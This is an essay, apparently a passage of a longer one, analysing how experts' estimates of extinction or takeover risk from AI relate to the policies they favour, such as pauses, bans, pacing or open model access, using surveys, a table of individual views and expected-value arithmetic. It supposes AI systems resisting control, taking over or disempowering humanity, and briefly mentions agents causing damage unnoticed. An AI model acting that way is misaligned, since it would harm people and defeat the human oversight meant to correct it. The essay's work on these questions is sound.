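| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| The current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Respondents were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about falling behind a rival. Even so, more of them wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress.

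Depending on the wording of the question, 41 to 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, while only 35 percent wanted AI progress to slow down. Even if everyone who wanted a slowdown put the risk that high, another 6 to 17 percent of respondents did too but didn't want a slowdown. This is an estimate, because different random subsets of respondents answered each question. It is coherent to see a risk that high and not want a slowdown if you think slowing down wouldn't make AI safer, or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

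Respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 70 percent wanting society to give it higher priority. The results of the cost-benefit models were likewise clearer for safety spending than for building AI.

One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This matters for policy because someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears a takeover could both answer 10 percent and want different laws. The answers are also old. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

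### A priority that nearly everyone accepts

Few surveys ask the same people for both a probability and a choice between policies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came fairly close. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered questions. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

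Audience members also said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent. Since 35 percent of the audience still put the risk below 40 percent, at least 31 percent both gave an estimate that low and agreed with the statement.

That statement is a poor test of what policy someone wants, because a campaigner for a ban and the head of an AI company can both sign it without changing their plans. It comes from a 2023 declaration whose signatories include Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

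The audience had chosen to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its estimates are weak evidence of what the public thinks. During the talk, people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. An estimate that can move 12 points in an hour is probably too loosely held to determine someone's policy on its own.

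### Fourteen people

Individuals give more detail than surveys do, but rarely all in one place. In an essay for TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a plan for surviving superintelligence and that people would have to get it right on the first critical try. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave his estimate at a summit in October 2026 and called it an intuitive judgement based on his experience, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, published his estimate in a Thanksgiving letter to his family, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*.

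Other people oppose a slowdown. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as quoted in TIME's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. The programmer Armin Ronacher shares many of Amodei's worries but strongly opposes his plan to pace AI and wants public access to the models instead (Ronacher 2026, *P(doom)*). The forum writer wolajacy accepts a moderate risk and would still go ahead, fearing that a pause would end the investment boom (wolajacy 2026, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*).

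| Person | Estimate and event | Date of estimate | Policy | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Near certainty that everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence | 2023 | Worldwide ban with no end date | There is no plan and no second try |
| Imagining the Digital Future essay | Extinction "could be more likely than not" | January 2026 | International ban on more powerful AI | Other measures leave too much risk |
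| Irving | About 50%: everyone dies because of AI smarter than people | October 2026 | Pause now | Nobody will settle the main disagreements in time |
| Jurkovic | About 50%: AI destroys or disempowers humanity by the end of 2030, without a large slowdown | November 2026 | A deliberate slowdown | The risk depends on the slowdown |
| Turner | One in three: AI kills humanity within ten years | October 2026 | Slow only the largest training runs | Researchers need more time to understand new models |
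| Alexander | 33%: extinction from AI | 2023 | Global pause lasting decades; failing that, careful companies stay ahead | Stopping alone gives up the lead |
| Christiano | 22%: AI takeover | 2023 | Safeguards that companies must have before scaling up; ideally a long global pause | The world is not united enough for the pause |
| Amodei | 25%: things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Pacing, but no full stop | Authoritarian states must not build AI first |
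| Hubinger | Over 10%: AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026 | No law proposed; works on alignment at Anthropic | Anthropic is trying its best |
| wolajacy | A "moderate existential risk", with no number | November 2026 | No pause | Never building superintelligence is worse |
| Aaronson | 2%: the AI race is a central cause of extinction | 2023 | Proceed with extreme caution | AI is about as likely to save humanity |
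| LeCun | Effectively zero, in Field's description | 2023 | Treats the debate as premature | The dangerous technology is still far off |
| Newport | Doubts that long-running agents alone can become superintelligent | September 2026 | Stop work on those agents now | They do enough lesser harm, and stopping costs little |
| Ronacher | Expects no extinction, even if nobody slows down | September 2026 | No pacing; make companies share their models | Wide access limits the power of a few companies |

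The estimates broadly fit the policies. Everyone in the table who puts the risk at about 50 percent or more wants a halt or a large slowdown. Below that level, the estimate is a poor guide to which policy someone advocates. Newport, for example, wants a more immediate stop than Turner does, though to a much narrower range of work.

Several people have changed what they say, so a reader who pairs an old estimate with a new policy could find a contradiction that the person has already resolved. In September 2026 Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at one in three, with no date. In October he gave the same figure for AI killing humanity within ten years, which is a narrower event unless he expects any takeover to be quick and lethal. Amodei's 25 percent predates his recent essays, in which he says the right choices can make the risks very small. Alexander published his estimate three years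 before the policy in the table.

### One in three, and two policies

Turner and Alexander both put the probability of AI catastrophe at about one in three. Turner would slow the largest training runs at the leading companies and let smaller developers continue, for instance an Indian start-up with an AI assistant for farmers. Alexander would most like the whole world to pause for decades.

Neither has published the conditional risks that would explain the difference, but some hypothetical ones would. Suppose both think that Turner's slowdown would lower the risk from 33 to 20 percent and lose almost none of V, while a 30-year pause would lower it to 5 percent. By the delay formula, the pause is better than the slowdown only if it loses less than 15.8 percent of V. On a person-affecting view, each year of delay loses roughly 1 percent, so the pause loses too much, while on an impersonal view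 it loses almost nothing and is the better policy.

Turner and Alexander could therefore agree about what AI will do and disagree only about whose lives count, or they could share the same values and disagree about what a slowdown achieves. Turner may also want a pause but be asking instead for what he thinks companies might accept.

### Halting at 50 percent and at 99

Irving and Yudkowsky both want companies to stop now, although Irving thinks humanity has about an even chance of avoiding catastrophe and Yudkowsky thinks it has almost none. To justify the same policy, they need different beliefs about what a halt would achieve.

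If a year's delay loses 1 percent of V, then under the delay formula Irving has to believe that each year of delay reduces the risk by at least 0.5 percentage points to justify it. Yudkowsky, who puts the risk at 99 percent, has to believe in a reduction of only 0.01 points.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he estimates that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 percent to maybe 2, which he considers better than nothing. If people are certain to build superintelligence, that extra percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. But if people can choose whether to build it, the remaining 98 percent risk exceeds even the 97 percent limit on acceptable risk from Bostrom's simplest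 model. Someone with Yampolskiy's beliefs can therefore coherently support safety research and also want nobody to use the results to build superintelligence.

### Two reasons not to slow down

Ronacher and wolajacy both oppose slowing down, but they disagree about the danger. Wolajacy thinks a pause would scare off investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money for research. Progress would then depend on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

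Suppose wolajacy's moderate risk is 20 percent and a pause would lower it to 10. The pause is worthwhile unless it loses more than 11.1 percent of V, which on a person-affecting view means a delay of about 11 years. So wolajacy has to expect either a winter longer than that or a pause that removes much less risk. The essay's claim that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk isn't enough by itself, because wolajacy also says Moore's law works in the long run, so a winter would postpone superintelligence rather than prevent it.

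Ronacher does not expect extinction, so for him pacing has almost no benefit. Pacing would also leave a few American companies to decide who can use a powerful technology that they trained on everyone's data, a drawback that Amodei's supporters may underrate. If pacing would halve the risk of extinction, but the extra power of those companies would make a good future 0.5 percent worse, Ronacher is right to oppose it as long as the risk is below about 1 percent.

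Ronacher's alternative is harder to defend at higher probabilities of catastrophe. He argues that if everyone could run the same models on similar terms, no company could operate on the scale that now lets agents do damage unnoticed. But nobody can recall a model after millions of people have downloaded it. Someone who thinks there is even a small chance that a model is dangerous would want to be able to withdraw it, so Ronacher needs to be more confident about safety than an opponent of pacing who wants models to stay private.

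### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic at 27, after three years there and at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, he left the industry. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of AI.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job. The two men did different work, so this isn't a clean case of one belief leading to two choices. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safe. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and that companies are going too fast has an obvious reason to leave a pretraining job, but a safety job might be worth keeping even at a company they wish would stop.

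If Hubinger's work lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation. He has to believe this benefit outweighs any harm he does by staying, such as by making Anthropic look safer than it is or helping it sell models sooner. Coxon has to believe he could do more good outside the company than inside it. His departure alone probably slowed AI very little, since Anthropic can hire someone else, but Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders was already calling for limits on AI, so it is hard to say how much difference Coxon made.

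A resignation is better evidence of sincere worry than an online post, because the person resigning usually gives something up. Staying is not evidence of insincerity, for the reasons that apply to Hubinger. People also leave for reasons unrelated to extinction. Turner left Google DeepMind after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that, he wrote, lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

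The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, just after he received a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman made this decision both because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. The second reason means he was giving up less than it might appear, so his move is weaker evidence of how worried he was.

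### What the word covers

Some apparent contradictions disappear once we know which event an estimate refers to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that people in the field widely recognise the threat from misaligned AI, and cites as evidence Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation.

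A longer quotation in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) shows that Amodei's figure covered both something going wrong with the model itself and something going wrong with people, organisations or nation states. The figure therefore includes, for example, the risk that a dictator uses an obedient AI to seize power.

Which policies make sense depends on how much of the risk comes from misaligned AI and how much from people misusing AI. Suppose a 20 percent risk is split evenly between the two. A perfect alignment method would leave about 10 percent, and a policy that slowed only careful companies could increase the risk from misuse. Someone who read the whole 20 percent as misalignment risk would find Amodei's concern about authoritarian states out of place, although by his definition the risk from those states may be part of the number.

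### When the number already includes a policy

Jurkovic's 50 percent estimate applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI substantially. If he saw a 40 percent chance of such a slowdown and thought it would lower the risk to 10 percent, his overall estimate would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 percent, about the same as Turner's.

Turner told his audience that the outcome "depends on what we do next", but he gave his one-in-three estimate without specifying what he expects people to do. If he expects a slowdown, his estimate of the risk without one is higher than one in three, and the case for his policy is stronger than it looks. If he expects business as usual, Jurkovic is more worried than Turner.

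The same problem affects Irving's 50 percent estimate. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine whether everyone dies, so the estimate must combine his view of AI with his view of politics.

### Silence about the ideal policy

Some people may advocate weaker policies than they want. In the 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice*, Leahy and Gabe describe people they had often met in the AI safety community who think stopping work on AGI would be best but consider it infeasible. These people fear they would lose credibility by asking for a stop, so they campaign for something milder and avoid stating their real preference.

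Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because people who hide their beliefs can predict that others will draw false conclusions. They also think it works badly. Politicians and investors had told them that most safety experts disagreed with a halt, partly because so many of those experts publicly endorsed scaling policies. Each person who keeps quiet makes a halt look more extreme and makes it harder for the next person to speak up. They single out Christiano for "the loudest silence".

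Readers made several good objections. One compared the tactic to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaigning for $15. That is an ordinary compromise, dishonest only if the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at the organisations really believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, demanding that they confess would mistake honest disagreement for concealment. A reader with experience of animal advocacy thought few social movements would have succeeded without compromise.

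The minimum-wage comparison explains why supporting a second-best policy isn't a lie, but it doesn't excuse concealing an estimate when asked for it. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then went on to talk about jobs. Altman's answer was also about jobs. When the researcher Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world". One reader of the essay calls this a lie of omission, and it was at least much vaguer than his earlier statement. The same reader thinks anyone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe should report it fully to an elected government that asks.

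Christiano is a poor example of someone who stayed silent, since he published his preference for a long global pause the same year. His case also suggests that we can separate a person's ideal policy from their tactical one simply by asking about both, much as the interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis about a universal pause.

Until people answer such questions, the policy they advocate is weak evidence of the policy they want, which may be stricter or more lenient. One reader mentioned the "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one seem reasonable. A campaigner might therefore ask for a total ban but be content with licensing.

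### Salaries and sales

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune, so their employees may have a lot to lose from a ban. One reader of the essay on lying, adapting a remark by the novelist Upton Sinclair, suggested that it is hard to get people to say something when their salary, influence or status depends on not saying it.

Other critics suspect the opposite motive, that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, sees the extinction story as one the AI industry itself has imposed. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

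The marketing theory can explain both a warning and a silence, so it is not much use in a particular case. It also doesn't account very well for Irving and Turner, who don't work for AI companies but give higher numbers than Hubinger. Irving works at a nonprofit organisation, and Turner has left Google. They have other interests, since nonprofit organisations need donors and people who work on AI safety may gain from public alarm, but those interests would push them towards the same warnings whether or not the danger was real.

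Money plausibly explains how people act on their beliefs. An employee who owns shares in their AI company has a motive to think it is safer than its rivals. That is a reason to check the employee's claim that the company is safer, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that the employee is lying about their estimate of the risk.

### Numbers as badges

Field writes that online debate about AI has begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint when he compares p(doom) to an astrological sign. If people choose a number to show which group they belong to, and adopt that group's policies, the number and the policies will match even though neither supports the other.

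Field's experts fall into two clusters. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and wants AGI sooner, while the other sees it as an agent that may resist control and wants more caution. We would also expect these clusters among people who reason well from different premises. Field had the experts read short texts about AI, some of them alarming, and found only minor changes in their opinions. Stubborn group loyalty could explain this result, but it could equally well be that the experts had heard the arguments before.

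A better test is whether people change the policy they advocate when they learn something that affects the case for it. Someone who wants a pause because it would give researchers time should become less keen if the research stops producing results, but someone who supports a pause to show which side they are on will find another reason for it.

Some evidence suggests that many people don't have a settled estimate. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question. The graduates gave far lower figures when they first saw the odds of some other rare events. For people without a settled estimate, a mismatch between number and policy may only mean that the question was poorly framed.

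### Not wanting to know

People can also believe that they ought to do something and fail to do it. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and it would explain why someone who thinks AI will probably kill their children never writes to a politician.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he long resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared what he might conclude. He asked whether, if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of it within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. For the same reason, he never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that anyone who read it would become a vegetarian. He went on eating meat, with only slight discomfort.

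Gowers deliberately avoided forming a view, so his inaction didn't contradict his beliefs. A survey would have recorded him as having no strong view, and his inaction would have looked consistent with that. Many people with low or vague estimates may have avoided the question in the same way, and some people with high estimates have talked mostly to one another.

He has since joined the scientific panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, though he still doesn't know how worried he should be. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This reasoning supports joining whether the total risk is 2 percent or 50 percent.

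Most people can expect to make far less difference than that. If a year of campaigning lowers the risk by one in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation but adds almost nothing to the campaigner's own chance of survival. Someone with a high estimate who doesn't campaign may be weak-willed, but they may also doubt that campaigning would achieve even that much, or care mainly about themselves and their family. Their inaction is consistent with their estimate in either of the last two cases.
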